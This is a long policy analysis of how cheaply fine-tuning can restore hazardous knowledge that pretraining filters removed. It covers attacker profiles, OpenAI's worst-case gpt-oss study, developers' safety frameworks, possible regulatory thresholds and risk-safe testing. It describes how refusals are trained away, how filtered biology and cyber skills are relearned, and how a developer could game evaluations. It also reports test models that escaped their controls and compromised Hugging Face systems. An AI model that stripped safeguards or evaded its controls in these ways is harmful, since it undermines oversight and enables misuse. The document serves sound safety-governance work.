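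Steps are a reasonable unit for comparing two safeguards on the same model, provided the steps are the same size. Filtering did clearly better on that comparison, and it was a real advance over methods that failed within a few hundred steps. But the dollar cost is the fair measure of who could afford to take those steps, and Casper's "no basis" is too strong. The protein study showed that fine-tuning can supply what filtering withheld, at every size tested.

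Ratios can mislead in the same way. Glarou and Jaggi made a model 20 times harder to restore, which is a large relative improvement. But at the prices in the protein study, the 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning would cost about four cents. Glarou and Jaggi also describe the amounts of training as small in absolute terms.

Results from small models exaggerate the problem, however, because small models are cheap to train in the first place. The 305 million fine-tuning tokens in *Deep Ignorance* were about 1/1,800 of the pretraining data. If the fine-tuning cost $50, pretraining would cost roughly $90,000 at the same price per token. No safeguard on that model could keep the cost of restoring the knowledge above that, because anyone could train an unfiltered model from scratch instead. A safeguard on a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train could be far more expensive to undo.

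Whether filtering would use that room depends on whether larger models need more fine-tuning tokens to recover the knowledge, which is disputed. As a rough illustration, a model with 690 billion weights would be a hundred times as large as the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Computing would cost about $5,000 if the larger model needed the same number of tokens, and about $500,000 if the number grew in proportion to model size. Hardly anyone with a serious purpose would be stopped by a cost of $5,000, but most individuals couldn't afford $500,000. No study here tested recovery on a filtered text model larger than 6.9 billion weights, so the evidence doesn't favour either figure.

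### What the dollar figures leave out

All of these prices cover only the computing for a successful run. The largest omission is usually the cost of training data. Maiwald and colleagues did not count the cost of finding and preparing suitable material. They think this is reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant data is public, but warn that it may not be for other kinds of model. Their $50 estimate for *Deep Ignorance* also assumes that someone already has a suitable dataset.

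This omission could make filtering more useful than the prices suggest. If the model can't learn the missing subject without particular material, whoever controls that material can determine the cost of relearning. Maiwald and colleagues draw this conclusion and suggest that filtering may need to be combined with limits on access to the data or the models. But closely related data can substitute for the withheld material, so controls would have to cover that data too. They would also do little for subjects that libraries and the open internet already cover well.

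The prices also leave out the researchers' skill in preparing the data, choosing the training settings and recognising a failed run. Glarou and Jaggi counted only the settings that reached the target with the fewest tokens. This is the right way to test a safeguard, but it leaves out the search for those settings. Maiwald and colleagues note that some people may currently be unable to fine-tune a language model at all.

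That barrier is getting lower. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that filtering is not robust now that AI agents can write the code and do the fine-tuning. It urges developers of biological models to add other safeguards. In a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab, one model fine-tuned another without help for $426. This makes the argument plausible for routine training, although an agent still can't supply data that nobody has published.

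The published estimates of the resources needed to restore filtered knowledge could also be too high. Maiwald and colleagues tested only one method and think that others may need fewer resources. Some uses may require no relearning, because O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could answer questions about the removed subject when the prompt contained the relevant information. A person who has that information already has much of what the model would have provided, so the model may add little. It would help more if the person had trouble understanding or combining the information rather than finding it. Suppression after training did reduce filtered models' ability to use information in the prompt, so filtering and suppression complement each other, although no combination that the researchers tried withstood every attack.

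Even complete recovery only brings a filtered model back to the level of its unfiltered twin, which may not be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored about 50% on the original test, barely above the 46% it would get by always choosing the longest answer. The protein models belong to a family that predicts the removed class rather poorly even without filtering. In Wei and colleagues' study, a longer fine-tuning run raised the correlation between one set of predictions and laboratory measurements from 0.03 to 0.16, a clear gain but still a weak correlation.

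None of the studies had people use the restored models for a task. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects scores like theirs to biological risk, so "recovered for $80" means only that a benchmark score returned to its former value. For a much more capable model, the measured relearning cost could instead be too high. If its unfiltered twin were far above a capability threshold, the filtered model would cross that threshold well before it caught up with the twin. A safety tester would need to measure the cost of reaching the threshold itself.

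## What fast acquisition offers to people who intend harm

Someone can restore filtered knowledge to a small model for about $50, but how much danger this adds depends on more than the price. A person who intends harm also needs a copy of the weights, training data, the skill to use both, and a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Causing biological or chemical harm also takes laboratory skill and materials. Fast acquisition therefore helps people whose main obstacle was the cost of training, and anyone who can get the trained model from them.

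### Who could train the model

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might use an open-weight model into four groups. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. The last column of the table is an inference from the framework's descriptions of these groups.

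| Group | What its members can do | What cheaper training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run models with existing software, without changing the weights | Little directly, but they can download a version that someone else trained |
| Skilled developers | Use published fine-tuning tools on one machine | Skills that once took too much computing come within reach |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune a whole model and build agents around it | They can make more attempts for the same money |
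| Well-resourced actors | Work on the scale of an AI developer, with their own data | Little, because they could already pay |

Cheaper training matters most to skilled developers, but Tse and colleagues stress that the groups affect one another. Once a capable team has removed a model's safeguards and posted the result, ordinary users can download it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

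Suppose that n people can afford the training, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing it and posting the trained model. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10% for 100 people and 63% for 1,000. Cheaper training raises n. Once someone has posted the model, everyone else has to pay only to run it, although that is still a real obstacle for the largest models. Tse and colleagues think this risk is mostly limited to well-resourced actors because of the computing and expertise needed for such models.

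*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes threat actors more finely, using six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, facilities, money and time. It divides money into five bands, from below $1,000 to above $10 million. Someone in the lowest band could pay $50 to restore filtered knowledge. If the same job cost $500,000 on a model a hundred times larger, it would require a budget in the middle band, between $50,000 and $1 million. An estimate of acquisition speed is useful for risk assessment partly because it helps assessors compare the cost of fine-tuning with what different actors can spend.

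The two schemes differ on how much skill fine-tuning takes. Zhang places it at the fourth of five levels of AI skill, while Tse and colleagues place the lighter methods, such as LoRA, in the second of their four groups. The lower placement looks more realistic for routine jobs, now that companies offer fine-tuning as a service and AI agents can do some of it.

Developers' safety policies are often too vague for such comparisons. Zhang reviewed the policies of twelve developers in April 2026. One policy described an attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million of computing. Others mentioned only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and several described no attacker at all. DeepSeek, MiniMax and other major developers of open-weight models had mostly published no description of an attacker, even though they can't withdraw a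 model once they release its weights.

### Obstacles that cheap training leaves

An attacker needs less data if the model learns from fewer examples, but someone still has to find or write those examples. If the model lacks an arbitrary fact, no amount of computing can replace a source for it. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the difficulty of getting data limits misuse.

Judging the model's answers is a separate problem. Suppose a laboratory procedure has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the whole procedure is right only 36% of the time. An expert may notice a faulty step that a beginner might not suspect. The difficulty of judging answers also limits reinforcement learning, which needs a grader. A computer can check whether a program runs, but checking a new laboratory procedure usually means carrying it out.

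Fine-tuning a model doesn't give its user practical laboratory skills, a laboratory or controlled materials. Zhang draws on research into past weapons programs that identifies tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and can't fully write down, as a binding constraint. Zhang treats access to restricted facilities as a separate attribute, so an attacker can have plenty of money and AI skill without having that access.

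In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, beginners with access to leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as beginners with only internet search. This result required no fine-tuning. The trial tested written knowledge, so it doesn't show whether the beginners could have done the corresponding laboratory work.

Judging answers may be getting easier. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Better advice makes up for some inexperience, but not for a lack of equipment or materials.

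### The fullest public test

Before releasing the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI ran the most thorough public test of what an attacker could gain by fine-tuning. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger of the two models as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, could collect specialised data and had a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

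The researchers first used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained versions of it to do better in each field and compared these with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, also with three open models and human experts.

| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
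| o3 | One point ahead on one of four internal tests and behind on three; about level on outside tests | Level or behind |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | Generally ahead, sometimes by less than the measurement error | Not tested |
| Human experts | Ahead on some written questions, behind at finding errors in protocols | Not tested |

OpenAI had judged o3 below the level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

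Finding errors in protocols, the written instructions for laboratory procedures, remained the model's main weakness in biology. For one test, scientists with PhDs wrote up procedures they had used that were not available online, then introduced a mistake and described the outcome. The test covered 52 procedures, and 12 other experts provided the human baseline. Even after training aimed at this weakness, the fine-tuned model did worse than the experts, though better than the other open models.

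In cybersecurity, training barely improved the model's performance. The released model had never refused the test questions, so removing refusals could not help. Most of its failures came from mistakes that were not specific to cybersecurity, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early. No model, including o3, could complete an attack on any of the five practice networks without hints.

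An attacker can also let a model try again and again. Wallace and colleagues fitted the percentage of hacking puzzles solved within k attempts with

success = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for the model repeating its mistakes. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Repetition works for puzzles because it is obvious when an attempt has succeeded. A person with 367 suggestions for fixing an experiment would still have to work out which one was right.

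Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the true maximum. Their training data was small and incomplete, and they gave the model only simple tools.

### What the outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. Six were urgent, and METR later judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those and part of the sixth. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight.

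An earlier version of one protocol test overestimated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. The error could have affected the judgement of whether a model was dangerous, because this was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the experts.

OpenAI only partly followed the urgent recommendation to publish clear criteria for calling a model highly capable. It replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore check the scores but not whether those scores should have led to a different decision.

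The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this process did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to an unpublished draft.

METR points out an important case that OpenAI's study left out of its assumptions about attackers. A biology company could do major retraining and release the new weights, and other people could then start from a more capable model without paying for that work. The company needn't intend any harm, and Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless-looking data increased a model's hazardous abilities.

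### Why the result is a ceiling

In their gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues measured how high the model's score could go with about as much training as a capable attacker could afford. The study is often relevant to acquisition speed, but they did not report how little training the model would have needed to reach a chosen score.

Wallace and colleagues published a training curve for one biology test. It climbs past the experts' baseline, and its horizontal axis is linear in training steps, so readers can see roughly what fraction of the run each gain took. If a model made 80% of its total gain in the first tenth of a run, that gain would cost $100,000 in a $1 million run but only $5,000 in a $50,000 run. They don't give the cost of their run. The seven-figure budget is what they assumed an attacker would have, and they may have spent a different amount.

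The curve is also hard to interpret because the released model refused most of the questions in this test. Its score could rise because it had become more willing to answer, more able to answer, or both. Wallace and colleagues scored a version with only the refusals removed, so a reader can separate the two effects at the end of training, but not earlier. A curve that measured learning speed would have to start from the version that no longer refused.

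They also had no such curves for other models. They acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only thing that makes one model riskier than another, and that ease of fine-tuning could matter too.

### Modest gains and cheap recovery

OpenAI's results suggest that a large effort produces modest gains, while the filtering experiments suggest that restoring hazardous knowledge costs tens of dollars. Both can be true because the models had different capabilities before fine-tuning.

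OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning before release, and Wallace and colleagues didn't expect more of it to change the model's general abilities much. The model also seems to have had few gaps in its biology knowledge. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. But when Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model trained without that cut, it did about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests. Most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from ending refusals and using a web browser, so little of it required the model to relearn missing biology.

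The models in the filtering experiments lacked knowledge of the subject, and comparing them with their unfiltered counterparts showed how much they could regain. Suppose that an ordinary model scores 60 on some test, and the most anyone can get it to score is 66. A filtered version scores 30. Fifty dollars of fine-tuning might take the filtered version from 30 to 60, while a million dollars takes the ordinary one from 60 to 66. The fifty-dollar training only brings the filtered model to where the ordinary one began, even though its gain is five times as large.

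Which result matters more depends on the score at which a model becomes dangerous. If that score is 50, the ordinary model is already dangerous, and only the effort of relearning protects the filtered one. If it is 63, recovering the lost skill takes little effort but isn't enough to make a model dangerous, while the final gain is enough but takes a lot of effort. If it is 80, neither model is dangerous until someone finds a better method.

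This doesn't show that models generally need little training to recover filtered knowledge and much more to progress further. The studies used different training methods and tests, and gpt-oss is much larger than any of the filtered text models. The safest conclusion is that a developer can't use the modest gains in gpt-oss as evidence that a filter will withstand fine-tuning.

### Newer open models

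Much stronger open models than gpt-oss have since come out. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June, as similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). When Amazon (2026) compared its new Ergo model with other open models in December, it did not list gpt-oss among them. On a set of scientific tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 35.7%, compared with 9.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, from the previous generation of closed models, and 67.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

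Testing has not kept up with this risk. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with a published report of adversarial fine-tuning done before its release. No later public test appears to match the one on gpt-oss, at least in biology.

The closest recent work is on cybersecurity. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes an attack on a simulated company network. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps of the attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. These results are a warning about what people can already do with the model,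 but they don't measure what more training would add.

Developers have tried other precautions. Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, as Tse and colleagues describe. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, though its predecessor had scored only 33%. To know how much protection the removal gives, someone would have to measure how much fine-tuning it takes to bring the score back to 90.5%.

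The refusals that OpenAI had to train away may also be a smaller obstacle in other open models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared 52 models. The most cautious refused almost every dangerous biology question, and no open-weight model refused nearly as many.

### Marginal risk and the danger of small steps

The decision to release gpt-oss relied partly on marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the risk an open release adds beyond that of existing alternatives. A strict rule that ignored alternatives could block a model's release even when people can already download an equally capable one, which would prevent little harm and deprive users of the model's benefits.

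How risky a fine-tuned model looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models, which made gpt-oss look riskier relative to them than it was. In biology, they also compared it with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. The public couldn't use that version, but the researchers treated it as an upper limit on what an attacker might get from o3 by evading its safeguards. If attackers would get less than that in practice, the comparison makes gpt-oss look less risky than it was.

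A closed model is also a less permanent alternative than an open one, because its developer can change it. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer filters switched off, the model rarely refused one kind of dangerous request. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI fixed this before release, but a company can also fix a closed model afterwards.

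The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that it lets danger rise in small steps. If each release may add as much as δ to the existing risk, n releases can raise it by n · δ without any of them failing the test. The *International AI Safety Report* compares this to slowly boiling a frog and concludes that someone must first set a tolerable level of risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open release with the previous one a "slippery slope". Tse and colleagues give similar warnings, as do OpenAI's researchers.

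Marginal risk, the risk a new model adds beyond the alternatives, is a poor guide to a series of decisions, though it is a reasonable guide to any one of them. A developer can also check the model against a fixed limit, but people may find it harder to agree on the limit.

The same problem applies to learning speed. Suppose it costs $1 million to train today's best open model to a dangerous level, and each new release lowers that cost by 30%. No single release changes the cost much, but after ten releases it is about $28,000. If all the models had the same score before fine-tuning, a developer who compared only those scores would find no added risk at any step.

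## How safety thresholds could take acquisition speed into account

None of the four main safety texts in force in December 2026 uses acquisition speed as a measure. But some call for tests of fine-tuned models, repeat tests, or a safety margin (a gap between measured ability and a threshold, to allow for later gains). A developer could build a measure of acquisition speed into any of these.

### What the rules require now

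Three leading developers work under policies they wrote themselves. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was still current on December 2, when the company updated its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company was still applying the framework in September, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* uses it to classify Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

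Gaps in these policies can spread into law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary, and the Code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

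| | Fine-tuning during tests | Safety margin | When to test or report again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No rule | No numerical margin | Every three to six months, and on releasing a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | If it will release the weights | No numerical margin, but it treats any single test as a lower bound | On enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights or making another significant change |
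| Google | Not named | "Alert thresholds" that give warning before the critical level | When a new version has materially greater capabilities |
| EU Code | Named as one way to elicit abilities | Required, without a number | At trigger points set in advance, and when capabilities change materially |

OpenAI comes closest to testing what fine-tuning could add. It tries to match what an attacker could get out of a model, so its tests depend on how much access outsiders will have. OpenAI's example is fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights. It doesn't specify how much training to try, or whether to do the same for a closed model that customers can fine-tune.

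Under a footnote in the framework, however, when OpenAI fine-tunes a model that was below its "High" threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. That presumption is reasonable if the model learns new skills slowly, but poor if it learns them quickly. Measuring the model's learning curve beforehand would show OpenAI which is the case.

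Google's tests use scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), extra computing while the model answers, and "other augmentations", which could include fine-tuning, though Google doesn't mention fine-tuning specifically. Google decides whether a new version needs a full assessment by looking at characteristics such as its origin, size and scores on general benchmarks. Two models could match on all of these and still learn at very different speeds.

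Under the EU Code, testers must elicit a model's abilities at least as well as anyone who might misuse it could. The required amount of fine-tuning therefore depends on who those people are and what they can spend. The Code gives no figure for either.

### Anthropic's abandoned margin

Anthropic once had a threshold that was close to a measure of acquisition speed. Under the first version of its policy, in 2023, a model needed stronger safeguards if it could do certain dangerous things immediately or after further training that cost less than 1% as much as its original training.

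The same policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so tests had to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with improvements in training methods. For example, three times the computing with methods three times as efficient gives nine times the effective compute.

Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024. It had found that specific methods can go out of date, and it judged that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. In a review from that month, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes, the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer. It had used rough predictions instead, because its techniques could not give confident ones. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved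 smoothly, but said that quantitative predictions "may become necessary".

The replacement rules required tests that matched the effort of likely adversaries, along with informal estimates of how later research would change the results. Version 3.4 has neither requirement. Anthropic now publishes reports arguing for its view of the overall risk. These reports can include evidence on learning speed, but they don't have to.

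This history is the best practical argument against a precise margin. It is a weaker argument against measuring acquisition speed, because the buffer required a forecast about future, larger models. A developer can train an existing model to find out how much fine-tuning it needs to learn a given skill.

Google kept a buffer but gave it no fixed size. Its alert thresholds should flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google may adjust the thresholds if the rate of progress makes the buffer too small, and it can raise them if a model that sets off an alert turns out to be far from the critical level. A model that learns quickly from fine-tuning would be an equally good reason to widen the buffer, although Google doesn't list it as one.

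The EU Code's margin must allow for gains in capability after the assessment and for tests that failed to reveal everything a model could do. Developers must also consider outside trends, which the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin says include forecasts of algorithmic efficiency, computing use and data availability. All three affect how much it takes to teach a model something, so a signatory would struggle to apply the margin well without some estimate of acquisition speed.

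### Responsibility for modified models

Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties for the modification if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risks. The Commission treats it as an indicator of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

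The filtering experiments suggest that this indicator does not capture most of what matters for acquisition speed. In *Deep Ignorance*, the fine-tuning data was about 1/1,800 the size of the pretraining data. A modification of that relative size would use about 1/600 of the computing needed to reach the Commission's threshold. The indicator does spare thousands of small companies from duties they could not carry out, but it leaves only the original developer with a duty to consider modifications that need little computing. The best time to consider them is before release.

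The US Congress has passed none of the three major AI proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

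A limit on how much capabilities grow from one model to the next wouldn't necessarily control how quickly a single model learns. The natural time to consider acquisition speed would be when deciding whether to approve a model for release, particularly if its weights will be open.

### Two equal models under different rules

The harmless geology test from earlier shows how the choice of rule affects two models with equal scores. Suppose a regulator requires safeguards for models that can score 60%, and the people it worries about can spend up to $50,000.

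As before, A and B both start at 25% and finish at 70% after 50,000 examples. At $5 an example, however, reaching 60% costs $1,000 for A and $100,000 for B. With 2,000 examples, A scores 65% and B scores 42%.

| Safeguards required if the model | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| scores 60% before fine-tuning | No | No |
| scores 60% after 50,000 examples | Yes | Yes |
| scores 60% after 2,000 examples | Yes | No |
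| can reach 60% for less than $50,000 | Yes | No |

The models come apart only when the rule includes a realistic budget.

A margin that widens for fast learners does the same job. Let T be the threshold and, as before, S(c) the score after an amount c of training. If the margin equals the gain from that training, the model needs safeguards when

S(0) ≥ T − [S(c) − S(0)]

With 2,000 examples, A gains 40 points, so its alert level is 60 − 40 = 20%. B gains 17 points, so its alert level is 43%. Both score 25%, so only A is above its alert level.

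Subtracting S(0) from both sides and rearranging gives S(c) ≥ T, so setting a margin from a measured gain gives the same result as testing whether the fine-tuned model reaches T. Checking whether the model's cost to threshold is within the training budget also gives the same result, provided that extra training never makes the model worse. A margin is useful when testers can't or shouldn't train the model on the skill itself, because they can estimate the gain from a harmless subject or an earlier model.

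Stating the result as a cost has the advantage that regulators can compare it with attackers' budgets, such as the bands in Zhang's scheme.

The disadvantage is that tests often end before the model reaches the threshold. If B's developer stopped after 5,000 examples, it would know only that reaching the threshold costs more than $25,000, which isn't enough to clear a $50,000 limit. It would have to continue to at least 10,000 examples, because a cheap test with a negative result can't rule out success by a well-funded attacker.

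### When training gets cheaper

B's $100,000 is today's price. If it falls by a fraction r each year, the cost after t years is

cost(t) = cost(0) · (1 − r)ᵗ

If B's cost falls 30% a year, it will be $70,000 after one year and $49,000 after two. If B stays on its developer's machines, the regulator could clear it now and require another test within two years. The developer could then restrict fine-tuning or screen customers' training data more closely.

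Once a model's weights are published, further testing can reveal a problem, but the developer can't withdraw the model. The regulator would therefore have to decide how long the protection should last and require a higher cost at release. To stay above $50,000 for five years at the same rate of decline, the cost would have to start at about $297,000 (50,000 divided by 0.7⁵). B's cost is well below that, so under this rule its developer could sell access to B, including fine-tuning, but could not publish the weights. This is a reason to set stricter conditions for open weights even if the people who download them have no worse intentions than those who buy access.

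However, nobody knows next year's price. A new method might cut the number of examples needed tenfold in a month, which would make the smooth curve wrong. Regulators could set the limit in examples and computing instead of dollars and look up current prices each year, but that would account only for falling prices. To account for better methods, they would also need to order new tests when someone publishes a much more efficient way to train.

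An attacker's budget doesn't depend on what the developer spent, so a share of the original training cost is a poor basis for the limit, even though it avoids a fixed dollar figure. Under Anthropic's 1% rule, which used such a share, the limit would be $3 million for a model that cost $300 million to train and $900 for one that cost $90,000.

Frequent testing can leave teams too little time to improve their tests, which is why Anthropic went from a three-month to a six-month schedule in 2024. The EU Code allows lighter tests at intermediate points, and these would suit measuring acquisition speed. A developer could repeat a short trial on a few hundred harmless examples whenever methods or prices changed, and do the full measurement only if the trial's result was different.

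### Dependence on the tester's skill

An unskilled tester will need more examples and more money than a skilled one to bring a model to the threshold. The measured cost is only an upper limit on the lowest possible cost, so it can make a model look safer than it is. If a safety rule requires this cost to be at least $50,000, a model passes when one team spends $60,000, even though a better team might have done it for $15,000.

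Ordinary capability tests have the same weakness, since a poor prompt also makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. Google acknowledges that others may put much more effort into eliciting abilities than it puts into assessing risk, and takes this as a reason for caution.

Regulators could ask several independent teams to teach the model a skill and use the lowest cost any of them achieved. They could also apply a safety factor, as engineers do. With a factor of four, a model would pass a $50,000 limit only if teaching it the skill cost at least $200,000 in the test. Any factor they chose would be a guess at first. To base it on evidence, researchers could have ten teams teach the same harmless skill to the same model and compare their costs. A dollar limit would be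 workable if the costs varied by a factor of three, but close to meaningless if they varied by a factor of a hundred. Even then, one good team could still usefully compare two models.

### Gaming the measure

A developer that wants to pass could make a model look slow to learn by choosing poor training settings, writing unhelpful examples or picking a subject that the model learns badly. The developer could also train the model to resist the particular fine-tuning used in the test, while leaving it easy to train in other ways.

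The dispute over perplexity shows how quickly this problem arises when someone proposes a single number. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and equals 2 to the power of the average loss in bits. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a possible measure. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

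A limit on acquisition speed would encourage similar behaviour if it covered only one training method. A model might learn slowly from worked solutions and quickly from rewards, and the experiments on hidden abilities found large differences between the two methods. The rule would need to be based on whichever method reaches the threshold with the least training.

Measuring only how fast the score rises would be worse still. A developer could train A to 59% before release. The model would then look like a slow learner because it had little left to gain, even though two or three more examples might take it over the threshold. A developer couldn't manipulate cost to threshold this way, because training the model further before release reduces the fine-tuning it still needs.

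Outsiders can prevent much of the rest by choosing the subject and the examples themselves, after the developer has fixed the version it plans to release. If a developer responds by making a model expensive to retrain by every method that skilled testers try, the rule has worked. It is difficult to distinguish such a model from one that resists only the known tests, and doing so again depends on how good the testers are.

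### Fast learners with good uses

The chemists who have sixty measurements and don't expect to get more benefit most from a fast-learning model like A. A rule that treats fast learning as a hazard could keep the best models from small laboratories, while doing little about slower models that someone with money can still train.

Part of this objection rests on a misunderstanding, because the rules in the example take speed into account only when the model can reach the threshold. A model that learned geology very quickly but could never score more than 50% would need no safeguards. Developers can also measure speed in the subject of concern, so that a model that learns materials science quickly but the hazardous skill slowly isn't restricted.

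The objection is harder to answer for a model that learns everything quickly, including hazardous subjects. A developer that hosts the model can offer fine-tuning to most customers, check the data they send and reserve sensitive subjects for people it has vetted. If it releases the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model on any subject, so its only choice is whether to release them. Google's framework allows the benefits of an open release to justify weaker protection of the weights. That position is defensible, but a company that takes it should know how little it would cost others to retrain the model, because this is a large part of the risk.

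### Testing without creating the hazard

A successful test on a hazardous skill would leave the tester with a hazardous model and a set of training examples that can teach the skill. The examples may be the more lasting problem, because deleting the model doesn't remove them and someone who obtained them could use them to fine-tune other models.

A LoRA correction is also a small file, so it is easy to steal. A thief couldn't use it without the original weights, but could if the developer later published them. Testers would need to destroy the file before the weights are published, or guard it for as long as the model remained in use.

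Most testing should use harmless proxy subjects, and only a few authorised teams should measure hazardous skills directly, to check the proxies. Those teams would stop as soon as the model reached the threshold, since going further would add danger without changing the decision. If the proxies predicted the direct results within a known factor, other developers could apply that factor to their own proxy results without repeating the hazardous tests.

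The machines also need protection from the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that models under test with reduced safeguards got past their controls and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Testers could easily make the same mistake in an acquisition test, since they start with a model that seems weak and try to make it stronger.

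OpenAI has since made close monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models. The monitoring takes about 20% more computing, which would add $10,000 to a test that used $50,000 of computing. That cost is modest, and testers should monitor from the first training step instead of waiting for a worrying score.

### Disclosure and outside evaluators

Publishing a result can do harm even without the method. If a developer reported that a hazardous skill could be added to an open model for exactly $1,000, attackers would know which model to start from. The developer could give the exact cost to the regulator and publish only a range, such as "above $50,000", along with the date and the version it tested. For models that fall below the limit, it is safer to announce only the decision not to release the weights.

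Developers should publish the limit before testing so that outsiders can check the decision as well as the scores. OpenAI did not do this for gpt-oss.

Anthropic's rules for its risk reports offer a partial precedent for handling sensitive details. The company discloses that it has removed something from the public version, and outside reviewers, when it uses them, judge whether the removals were justified. At least 200 employees receive the complete reports, which is a sensible check on management. But that is far too many people to be given a working recipe for teaching a model a hazardous skill.

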